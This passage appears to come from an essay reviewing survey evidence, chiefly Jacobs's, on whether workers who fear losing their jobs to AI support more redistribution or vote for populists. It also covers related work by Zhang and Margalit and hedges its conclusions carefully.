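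Earlier research gives reasons to doubt the assumption. Jacobs reviews studies that link automation to votes for right-wing populist parties, many of which don't favour more generous welfare, and notes that welfare payments seem to have done little to prevent this shift in votes. He suggests that people lose more than a wage when they lose a job. To test this, he sorted workers by what they valued most about their work. A third chose purpose, learning or contributing to society; 26% chose pay and benefits; 23% chose the company of other people; and 17% chose status.

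His data on redistribution cover only Britain and support the assumption weakly. Among workers who most valued the company of others, those who thought AI more likely to replace them were slightly further left in their economic views. A difference of one standard deviation (SD) in expected replacement went with a difference of 0.12 SD in those views. The link was similar but less certain for workers who most valued status, and close to zero for those who most valued pay or purpose.

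Jacobs then measured the threat differently, by whether people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. This time, among workers who valued pay or purpose, those who expected harm wanted more redistribution. The link appears in different groups depending on how he measures the threat, so I wouldn't rely on the result for any one group.

Expecting AI to take your job is also a poor measure of fear. People who thought it likely were, if anything, more positive about AI's effect on politics. Of the workers who expected AI to replace them and valued something other than pay, about half thought it would be good for the availability of work in their industry. Some may be AI enthusiasts who expect to move on to something better. Workers who expected AI to harm their whole industry were much gloomier about politics, and in Britain they were more likely to call the political system "rigged".

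Fear of replacement had no clear relationship with voting for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups. So the survey doesn't show that AI is pushing workers towards populists or uniting them behind redistribution. Jacobs questioned people only once, so the survey can't show cause and effect. For example, people who already think the system is rigged may expect the worst from AI for that reason.

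Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which American workers read about the threat of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Losing a job seems to affect support for welfare spending much more than fearing job loss does. The political scientist Yotam Margalit followed the same Americans through the financial crisis and reported in 2013 that those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, especially if they were Republicans. The change faded as they found work again. If AI left people permanently without work, their support for redistribution might last, but Margalit's study can't confirm this because most participants could expect to work again. Politicians would also get little warning, since many voters may not demand help until after they have lost their jobs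 and the bargaining power that went with them.

Displaced workers may demand more than money. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. About three-quarters would leave for their full current salary or less, but 20% refused even 120% of it. The refusal rate was 23% among those who most valued purpose and 14% among those who most valued pay. Some displaced workers might therefore press for limits on AI, or for the state to create jobs, rather than for a basic income. But the offer was hypothetical, and the people who refused it still had their jobs. People who have already lost theirs may be much more interested in the money.
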